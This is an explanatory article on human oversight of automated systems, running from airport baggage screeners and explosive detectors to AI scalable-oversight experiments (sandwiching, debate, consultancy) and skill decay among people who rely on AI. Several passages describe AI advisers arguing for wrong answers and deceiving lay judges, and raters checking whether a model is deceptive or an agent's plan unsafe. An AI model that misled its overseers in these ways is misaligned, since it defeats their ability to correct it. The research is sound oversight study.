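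Knives were an exception. Michel and colleagues point out that a knife has few distinctive features, especially when rotated, and can look like a pen. They also warn that learning may carry over only to objects that closely resemble the practised ones. Another team found that screening performance fell sharply when people saw new images from the same categories instead of the ones they had practised on.

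Every bomb in these tests had a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive, connected by wires, and screeners can learn to look for those parts. But a passenger could carry the explosive alone and add the other parts after the checkpoint. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) explains that even well-trained screeners struggle with bare explosives, which often look like a harmless lump of organic material. As with the Berlin students who had practised only on missed alarms, training on one kind of problem leaves people unprepared for another that requires looking for something else.

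### Rare threats

In training, half of the bags may contain a threat, but hardly any do at a checkpoint. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, cites experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) and others in which people were more likely to miss a target when targets were rare. A separate problem is that attention declines during a long watch. European rules address this by giving screeners a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes at the screen.

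People do not necessarily get worse at telling threats from harmless objects when threats are rare. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a later study by Wolfe's group for the view that the proportion of targets changes a person's threshold for reporting one but not their d′, which measures how well they tell targets from other objects. Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2.5. When half of the bags contain a threat, she sets her threshold in the middle (c = 0), finds 89% of the threats and wrongly rejects 11% of the harmless bags. If she raises her threshold to c = 0.75 because threats are rare, she finds only 69% of threats and wrongly rejects 2% of harmless bags.

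A training score can therefore overstate how many threats a screener will find at work, even if she remembers everything she learned. More of the same practice may not help much, since she already has the skill.

### Planting threats in real work

Many airports try to counter this effect with threat image projection, which inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When a screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the system inserted it. If it did, she examines the bag again without the false image. If not, staff search the bag. A message also appears if she does not report an inserted threat in time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

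A screener thus learns about her misses within seconds, feedback that most supervisors lack. She also gets this feedback often. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million inserted threats that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The average screener saw 345 of them every six months, whereas she might never see a real bomb.

The screeners' hit rate, the share of inserted threats they found, rose over the four years and eventually reached 90%. The screeners may have become more skilled, the airport may have hired better people, or the screeners may have come to recognise the images. The airport had two libraries, each with about 1,000 images of some 250 objects from four angles, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. At the average rate, someone who worked there throughout would have seen each object at least four times. All the screeners at the airport worked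 with inserted threats, so there was no comparison group for measuring how much the feedback had helped.

Covert tests gave a more realistic measure. The airport recruited people to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found the items in 79% of 1,184 tests, a lower rate than for inserted threats. Screeners whose hit rate on inserted threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item, which would mean a chance of about 85% instead of 79%.

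Some inserted images look artificial, which can make them easier to detect. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in one image in six, but they had only a small effect on detection.

More seriously, the system cannot measure false rejections. Screeners also reject bags because of large bottles of liquid or laptops that passengers should have taken out. The airport's records did not separate these rejections from mistakes, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate d′. Some of the rise in the hit rate could have come from screeners rejecting more bags of every kind.

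The feedback can also lead a screener who has only ever seen inserted threats to assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the system reports that it inserted nothing. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly because such tests remind screeners that a threat can be real.

### When a machine looks for explosives

Bare explosives are hard for people to recognise, so some airports use machines that detect explosive material. In most countries, staff automatically search any bag that sets off an alarm. In others, the screener sees a red frame around the suspicious area and decides whether the alarm is real, and so supervises the machine.

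In an experiment that CASRA describes, David Huegli and colleagues tested 122 screeners on a simulated checkpoint with three kinds of detector. The first resembled the machines then in use, and the second was less sensitive but raised fewer false alarms. The third was the standard detector switched on for only a quarter of the bags, to save time while keeping the checks unpredictable to terrorists.

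| Detector | Explosives it marked | False alarm rate | Alarms that were right | Alarms screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Standard, on a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns nearly match, so screeners followed about as many alarms as were correct. But with the standard detector, they dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, so some of the alarms they followed must have been false. They found fewer bare explosives than the machine would have found on its own.

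This is the reverse of automation bias. Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms begin to ignore true ones. The screeners still followed correct alarms more often than false ones and cleared most of the false ones, so the standard detector led to hardly more needless searches than the other two.

The screeners did much better with complete bombs, which they had learned to recognise. Two of the detectors marked only 21% and 61% of the bombs, but the screeners found between 79% and 88% with every detector, because they knew enough to look for the bombs it missed. With bare explosives, they couldn't rely on their own searching and didn't trust the detector either.

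The cry-wolf effect could be stronger at a real checkpoint, where explosives are rarer. About 9% of the images in the experiment must have contained explosives, given that 30% of the standard detector's alarms were correct. At airports, only 1% to 2% do, even counting inserted threats and covert tests. At that rate, 4% to 8% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, and a screener could clear a dozen framed bags in a row without making a mistake.

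If fewer than half of a detector's alarms are right, CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every marked bag for a search, or having the machine do so automatically. It does not suggest solving the problem with more training. Searching every marked bag is practical when the false alarm rate is about 5%, but at 20% staff would have too many bags to search. Newer scanners raise fewer false alarms, so the problem may shrink. Screeners would still have to look for guns, knives and any bombs the machine misses.

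### Frames in the wrong place

A detector can also draw attention away from a threat. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners with a simulated explosives detector. The detector sometimes put a frame around a harmless object when there was a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag, which the researchers call a miscue. They warned the screeners that this could happen and gave them 66 practice images with feedback after each.

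The screeners nevertheless missed more knives when the detector produced miscues. In the group with the most miscues, all of the detector's wrong alarms were on bags that contained a gun or knife, and all its other alarms were on bombs. A screener in that group who rejected every framed bag would have been right every time. Few could have noticed this or acted on it consistently, because miscues led them to miss more knives. Only eight of the practice images contained a gun or knife, so they had little chance to learn the pattern.

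Like CASRA, Huegli and colleagues recommend automatically sending marked bags for a hand search or giving screeners clear instructions, rather than giving them more practice. A person who opens the bag will probably find a knife even if the detector marked a different item.

Chavaillaz and colleagues compared how trained and untrained people use a detector. Thirty certified screeners, with 16 months' experience on average, and 31 students searched X-ray images for guns and knives. Half of each group could use the detector, which was right 75% of the time. It never cleared a bag that contained a weapon, but it sometimes marked a harmless bag or the wrong object.

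The aid raised the students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49, while the screeners scored about 2.3 with or without it. When the aid reported a weapon, the screeners agreed 76% of the time and the students 58%. The researchers suggest that the screeners had a better sense of how reliable the aid was, since 76% is close to its true reliability. The screeners may also have been better at seeing whether there was a weapon. Because the aid never missed a weapon, the experiment could not test for omission errors, in which a person overlooks a weapon that the aid failed to report.

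### Alerts about computer intrusions

False alarms and early mistakes also affect how people sort security alerts. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, built a simulated security operations centre where people judged alerts one after another, with recommendations from an AI tool. Some alerts were clearly harmless or clearly malicious, and others were borderline or misleading. The participants were familiar with technical systems and alerts, but not all were professional analysts.

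Within the single session, participants who saw a run of correct recommendations early on often began to accept nearly all of them, and decided faster. Those who saw misleading recommendations early tended to stay sceptical. They kept checking by hand and often overruled the tool, even after its advice had improved.

Malamas and Koutras showed everyone the same alerts in the same order, with the tool behaving in the same way, so these groups do not come from an experimental comparison. The sceptics may have differed in noticing the tool's early mistakes, perhaps because they knew more or were more careful from the start. Those mistakes may still have changed how they worked, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

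People also accepted recommendations more readily when the tool phrased them assertively, including some people who had previously been sceptical. A long run of confident recommendations sped up the shift towards accepting them automatically, while more varied levels of confidence encouraged people to think about each one.

Malamas and Koutras measured how quickly people decided and how often they accepted or overruled the tool, but they do not report what share of the misleading recommendations people caught. So their results cannot show whether the sceptics were better at spotting bad recommendations or just overruled the tool more often.

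### How much the feedback matters

A screener who misses an inserted threat learns of her mistake almost at once, but an analyst who dismisses a real alert may learn of it only if someone later discovers the break-in and traces it to that alert.

The airport results fit the idea that this feedback helps people learn. The screeners in Hardmeier and colleagues' study had years of experience but improved greatly once they practised regularly with immediate corrections. Similarly, students who discussed hard questions with a language model learned to distrust a misleading model only if they found out the right answers.

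But none of the airport studies isolated the effect of feedback. X-Ray Tutor differed from the other programs in several ways, and screeners may have found more inserted threats because they recognised the images. The evidence on analysts is weaker still. A single simulated session cannot show how much an analyst learns in the first months at work, so it provides no learning curve to compare with the screeners' 50 hours.

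The two jobs are also more alike than they first appear. A screener who wrongly clears a bag that the explosives detector has marked usually learns of her mistake only if the explosive was an inserted image or part of a covert test. Otherwise the passenger picks up the bag and leaves. As a supervisor of the detector, she may get about as little feedback as an analyst who closes an alert and hears no more about it.

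An employer could give analysts similar feedback by hiding staged intrusions among the real alerts. Airport experience suggests replacing the staged intrusions before analysts learn to recognise them, and recording how many harmless alerts the analysts treat as attacks. Some staged intrusions should set off no alert, so that analysts also practise finding what the software misses.

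## Whether AI assistance can replace training

Learning to recognise a correct result takes airport screeners months and radiologists years. Some AI researchers hope that people could skip much of this training if one AI helped them check another's work, an approach called scalable oversight or sometimes amplified oversight. Their main concern is future AI that knows more than any human supervisor, but the same methods could help an employer whose staff are new to the subject.

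Developers already face a version of the problem because they train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If the raters can't tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, the training rewards the model for sounding right.

### A test that experts can mark

Nobody can directly test whether people could supervise an AI that outperforms every expert, because no one could mark the answers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a substitute that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The method is known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

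1. Researchers choose a task that the model can do better than most people but worse than experts.
2. Non-experts use the model in any way they like to reach answers they trust. They may not consult experts or anything experts have written.
3. Experts mark the results.
4. The researchers change the method of assistance and try again.

For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and discredited claims. Doctors would then judge the advice. If a method worked reliably on many such tasks, people might eventually trust it where there are no experts to check the answers.

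Bowman and colleagues ran the first trial, using questions with known answers in place of experts. Some were exam questions from MMLU, which later researchers used to teach people about GPT-3.5's weaknesses, and the others were about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each story question, too little time to read the story, but they could chat with a language model as much as they liked on both kinds of question.

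| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone, though not as well as experts. But the results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group because that person did better alone than the model did, and so did not count as a non-expert for the test.

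### Where the gain came from

The participants may not have caught many of the model's errors. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggested that the exam results could be explained more simply if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole gain. Suppose a person knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. Alone, she would score about 57%, as the participants did. If she used the model's answer whenever she didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, she would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, close to the participants' 75.4%. The model may well do worse on questions that people find hard, so the close match is partly luck. But a person can gain this much without catching any error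 that she could not have caught alone.

The conversations are consistent with this explanation. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. This is weak evidence, because people probably ask more about questions they find difficult.

Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the story questions, where few people could have known the answer in advance. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story, a check that required no knowledge of the subject.

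### Debate before a lay judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges the debate. The judge may not know enough to find the flaw in a false argument, but the opposing AI can win the debate by pointing it out. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Each debate went as follows:

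1. The judge read a question with two possible answers and stated how likely she thought each one was.
2. Two debaters who had read the story each wrote an opening statement for their assigned answer, without seeing the other's. A statement could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge knew they were real.
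3. The judge updated her probabilities and could ask questions or point out what she found unconvincing.
4. The debaters replied in turn.
5. The judge either asked for another round or ended the debate. Everyone then learned the right answer.

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability she assigned to the right answer at the end and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who ended at once with 50% on each answer would score −1. A judge who continued once would score about −0.2 if she put 90% on the right answer and about −3.4 if she put 90% on the wrong one. The formula therefore rewarded judges for stating their real confidence and for not prolonging the debate needlessly.

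Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the debaters and advisers were people, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 took both roles, accuracy did not differ significantly (78% with debate and 80% with consultancy), partly because the model argued badly for wrong answers and seldom produced new evidence.

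In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story questions. Their program generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

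AI judges reached more correct verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but fewer when consultants were. This is encouraging for debate because future AI will probably argue better. However, the judges' only disadvantage was that they had not read the story, and a few genuine quotations could often make up for that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that debate experiments often use tasks like this, in which the judge lacks decisive evidence. When researchers tested mathematics, coding and logic tasks, again with AI judges, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy.

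### Judges who start with a false belief

Unlike many supervisors, the judges of the story debates had no opinion beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the main debate condition, each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model than the earlier experiments used.

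The share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Carro and colleagues take these results as support for using debate to supervise AI.

However, judges who ignored the debate and guessed between the two possible answers would also have improved, from 41.3% to about 50%. The final figure represents 53 of 92 judges, which is within the range that guessing could produce. Combining several judges' answers, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. That is still far below the 88% in the story experiment, perhaps because these debaters had no hidden text from which to quote decisive evidence.

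### When people know the AI is usually right

A judge has no reason to defer to a consultant who is wrong half the time. Most real tools are right far more often, so people are tempted to defer to them, and doing so usually works. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which people knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions after talking to a language model. They were right 69% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the model's answers. Another group first read the model's arguments for both possible answers and scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's own 75%. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper, reports that seeing both arguments did improve accuracy on questions the model got wrong. People may also have rejected more of the model's correct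 answers, which would have offset that gain.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban (an invented language), all of which were new to them. For each question, they stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, read a long answer from GPT-4 and researched the matter online. To guide their research, GPT-4 also gave half of them questions whose answers should reveal whether its argument was sound.

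The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. Someone who has just read a fluent legal argument may search for its key terms and find pages that seem to agree with it.

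The researchers designed the experiment to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. They tested only simple methods and caution that their results reveal little about more elaborate ones, such as debates with several rounds. But the experiment does show that time and internet access are not enough to make untrained people good at checking.

### When assistance spreads the AI's errors

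A much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), suggests that assistance can make people less likely to correct an AI. It draws on 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe, whether a model was being deceptive and whether statements about different cultures were true. The researchers treated the raters of each item, usually three people, as a committee and took their most common answer as its decision.

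Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. On 12.7% of the items, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues tried two forms of assistance. In the first, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. In the second, Google's Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it had high confidence in and left the rest to the rater.

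| | Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Committees right where the AI was wrong: unaided | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Committees right where the AI was wrong: assisted | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Overall accuracy: unaided | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Overall accuracy: assisted | 61.7% | 64.5% |

Gemini's help raised overall accuracy by two points, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. By the same rough calculation as for the radiologists who received wrong suggestions, d′ stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 with Gemini's help but fell from about 0.4 to 0.15 with Sonnet's.

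The loss also affected tasks where a missed error could be dangerous. Committees recognised 89.7% of unsafe detailed plans without assistance and 81.2% or 84.9% with it, though they became better at recognising safe plans when assisted.

Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, which is worse than chance. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so the justification for that answer may have been the most convincing, or people and AI may tend to make the same mistake. Gemini's method left people little to contribute. On the questions about cultures, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions.

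Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they collected the assisted and unassisted judgements in separate studies and cannot show that they assigned raters to them at random. They also classified the AI as right or wrong by its answers in a separate test, which could differ from the advice that raters saw. For two sets of factual questions, the model could search the web in that test but not when assisting people. The drop of about 15 percentage points is therefore an imprecise measure of the harm, but it matches what happened when radiologists and physicians received wrong advice.

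### Evidence without a verdict

The kind of help seems to matter a great deal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), also from DeepMind, tested whether people do better when the AI only finds evidence and leaves the decision to them.

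The study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, some accurate and some not. A fact-checking AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It also gave a confidence level, based on how often it reached the same verdict when run 50 times. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, while people recruited online with no special training in fact-checking were right 75.1% of the time.

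However, people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of assistance on these sentences, each with a different group of about 70 people. Only one form raised accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The group given it saw the search results and selected quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict.

The evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy did not fall (61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it). These figures imply that sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.9 to 1.2. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. A fourth group read arguments for both verdicts, as in a one-round debate, and did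 about as well as unaided people.

Showing people evidence without a verdict is promising, but the gain was only four percentage points. With nine forms of assistance, there was also a fair chance that at least one would look better by luck. Raters shown the same kind of evidence in a later round were 75.1% accurate on these sentences, which makes luck less likely, but they may have had more practice by then.

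Jain and colleagues also used the AI's confidence to decide which sentences people should check. They accepted its verdict when it was confident and otherwise took a vote among people who had seen the evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, better than the AI alone. Shi and colleagues tried many similar ways of choosing between human and AI answers on their broader set of tasks, and on average these did no better than relying on whichever source was more accurate.

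Even in the fact-checking study, people never saw about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors, because those were on sentences the AI was confident about. However good the supervisors became, they could catch at most 47% of the errors.

### What assistance leaves to learn

In the most successful experiments, the AI supplied knowledge that people lacked and saved them from searching for it. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human debaters showed the judge only 3.5% of a story on average. The fact-checking AI found relevant passages on the web. The supervisor still had to decide whether the passages settled the question.

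Judges differed widely in skill. The two best judges of the human debates were right in all 36 they judged between them. When judges were wrong, they had often made mistakes that training might prevent. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after the opening statements, before either debater could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in such cases. But in 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and training the judge would do little about that. Some wrong verdicts involved more than one of these problems.

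Supervisors also have to learn what kinds of errors the assistant tends to make. Bowman and colleagues' participants came to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer separately, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. Michael and colleagues' judges met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. They advised one another to ask for the text around a quotation and not to trust an adviser just for being responsive.

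These experiments provide little evidence about how quickly people learn such skills. Bowman and colleagues told participants the right answer after every question, but their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. Michael and colleagues gave their judges feedback after every debate but did not measure whether they improved. Most of those judges were also experienced debaters.

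Khan and colleagues gave judges no feedback after the initial training, to limit learning during the test. They had trained 30 judges and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with other judges' and whose explanations were soundest. The judges' 88% accuracy therefore shows what selected and trained people can do with AI debaters, and gives employers no reason to expect the same from untrained staff.

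The fact-checking study provides the best evidence on practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, when the raters had more experience. A rater who had joined every earlier round could have had up to seven hours of practice. The researchers drew on the same pool of people both times but did not track individuals, so some of the rise may be due to weaker raters dropping out.

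By the later round, seeing the evidence no longer improved accuracy on the doubtful sentences. Also showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than people working alone. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore hold them back once they have some experience. An employer can find out when that happens only by regularly testing supervisors with and without the assistant.

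## Whether a supervisor must be able to do the task by hand

A supervisor who has to redo the work herself when she rejects a tool's output needs to be able to do the task without the tool. Learning to do the task by hand may also help supervisors who never take over, by teaching them to recognize when the work is starting to go wrong.

### Controlling and watching

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested whether doing a task prepares people to monitor it. Participants either kept a cursor on a moving target themselves or watched an autopilot do it. Now and then the cursor began to respond differently, making it much harder to steer, and participants had to pull a trigger as soon as they noticed.

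Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, an earlier conference paper that appears to describe the same experiment, give more detail. Eighteen male students took part over six days, in three groups:

| First three days | Last three days | Detection in the last three days |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Monitored | Better than that of new monitors |
| Monitored | Controlled | Better than that of new controllers at first, but not by the second test day |
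| Monitored | Monitored | No better than that of new monitors |

People who controlled the cursor noticed the changes faster and more accurately than people who watched, and they kept some of this advantage when they became monitors. Three extra days of monitoring, with feedback after every trial, produced no measurable improvement in the third group. Replacing half of the monitoring practice with controlling the cursor therefore improved detection without lengthening the training.

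The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only six people. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who both controlled the cursor and monitored did about as well at monitoring as the later experiment's new monitors, who had never controlled it. If hands-on experience helps monitoring, the people who did both jobs should have done better. Perhaps the experience helps only if a block of controlling comes first.

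The 1982 paper concludes that monitors with hands-on experience rely on different perceptual cues from those without it. Controlling the system may have taught the experienced monitors which cursor movements to look for. The feel of the control stick cannot explain the benefit, because monitors don't use one.

Other experiments seem to contradict this one. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes a study in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft in zero visibility. They steered it sideways, vertically, both or neither, and left the rest to the autopilot. The only failures they missed were in a direction they were steering themselves. But all the pilots already knew how to fly by hand, so the study shows only that steering can distract a person from monitoring. A supervisor may do best to learn to do the task by hand, then watch while the machine does it.

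### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice its supervisors need. Designers automate what they know how to and leave people the rest, including emergencies. These are often the hardest parts of the job, but supervisors get little practice because the machine does the routine work. The first supervisors of a new system may cope well because they did the job by hand for years. Their successors will not have that experience, so a good early record is weak evidence of how well they will cope.

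The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* applies similar reasoning to AI. It asks when a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts would lose the judgment that comes from writing them. It argues that better AI can weaken oversight because people hand over more work and practise less. The article does not measure how quickly any such loss occurs.

Experts who rely on AI may forget how to do a task by hand, and beginners who rely on it may never learn. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, add that both groups may fail to notice. A surgeon who has stopped operating knows she is out of practice, but one who operates successfully with an AI's help may not realize that her own skills have declined.

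### How quickly unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on what happens when people stop practising. The loss of skill was close to zero immediately after training and averaged 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would by then do better than only about 8% of newly trained people. Skills that depend on thinking and accuracy faded more than physical skills and those that depend on speed.

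The figure for gaps of over a year may not be reliable. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review of 457 reports on skills that involve movement, points out that earlier reviews drew on few studies, most of them with short gaps.

Supervisors still do some of the work, however. A pilot using autopilot follows the flight and occasionally takes the controls. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well such pilots retain their flying skills. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different amounts of automation.

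The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids switched off. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying, such as tracking their position without a map display and deciding which navigation step came next.

The pilots also had trouble recognising failed instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the automatic warnings. Spotting a failed instrument is part of supervising, so pilots who lost that skill would be worse at noticing problems as well as taking over.

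Performance on these mental tasks was related to how much pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation does, for instance by checking its calculations. But some pilots may have been both more attentive and more skilled from the start. The researchers also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

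In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots trained until they were proficient, then stopped flying for four months. They could still handle the controls well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. American rules reflect this difference. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months if they want to fly by instruments.

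### The colonoscopy study

Doctors who use AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, may also lose skill. Sánchez cites a 2025 study from Poland of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards.

A before-and-after comparison like this cannot show that AI caused the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier in the second. Once AI was available, doctors might also have reserved it for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas. The remaining patients would then have had fewer adenomas, and the detection rate among them would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

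Even if the loss is real, patients may be better off with AI. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma by about 9 percentage points in one and 14 in the other. A clinic that always used AI could therefore find more adenomas than before, even if its doctors had become six points worse at finding them without it. The loss would matter when the system broke down or failed to mark a growth. None of these figures measures how many of the AI's mistakes the doctors caught.

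### Learning with an assistant from the start

Beginners who learn with AI have no earlier skill to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment for Anthropic to study how much such beginners learn. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

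The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which covered finding and explaining errors in code. The programmers who worked by hand had run into more errors during the exercises and resolved them on their own, which probably taught them to debug. They took about two minutes longer on average, a difference that could be due to chance, though four of the 26 did not finish the second exercise.

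Results varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took its code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
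| Started with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts scored almost as well on the quiz as those who had no assistant. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to work, so the better learners may have preferred to ask questions. Anthropic also notes that the quiz came straight after the exercises and may not predict long-term skill.

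A newer experiment comes closer to measuring supervision. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short program by hand, write another with a chatbot, and read only a description of what a third should do. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

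| Program | Faults found | Average time on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants caught more faults in the programs they had produced than in the unfamiliar one. They also rarely marked correct code as faulty in their own programs, while about one in eight of their marks on the unfamiliar program was wrong.

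Part of this advantage came from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the code they had written with the chatbot. Memory would help less with a real tool's mistakes, because the supervisor may never have seen a correct version. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of knowing a particular program than for the value of being able to program.

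People may understand even less when an agent edits the code directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game with either such an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent built a better game in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who pasted in the instructions and accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least.

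All the students then had to add features to their games without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, apparently because they started with a more complete game. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

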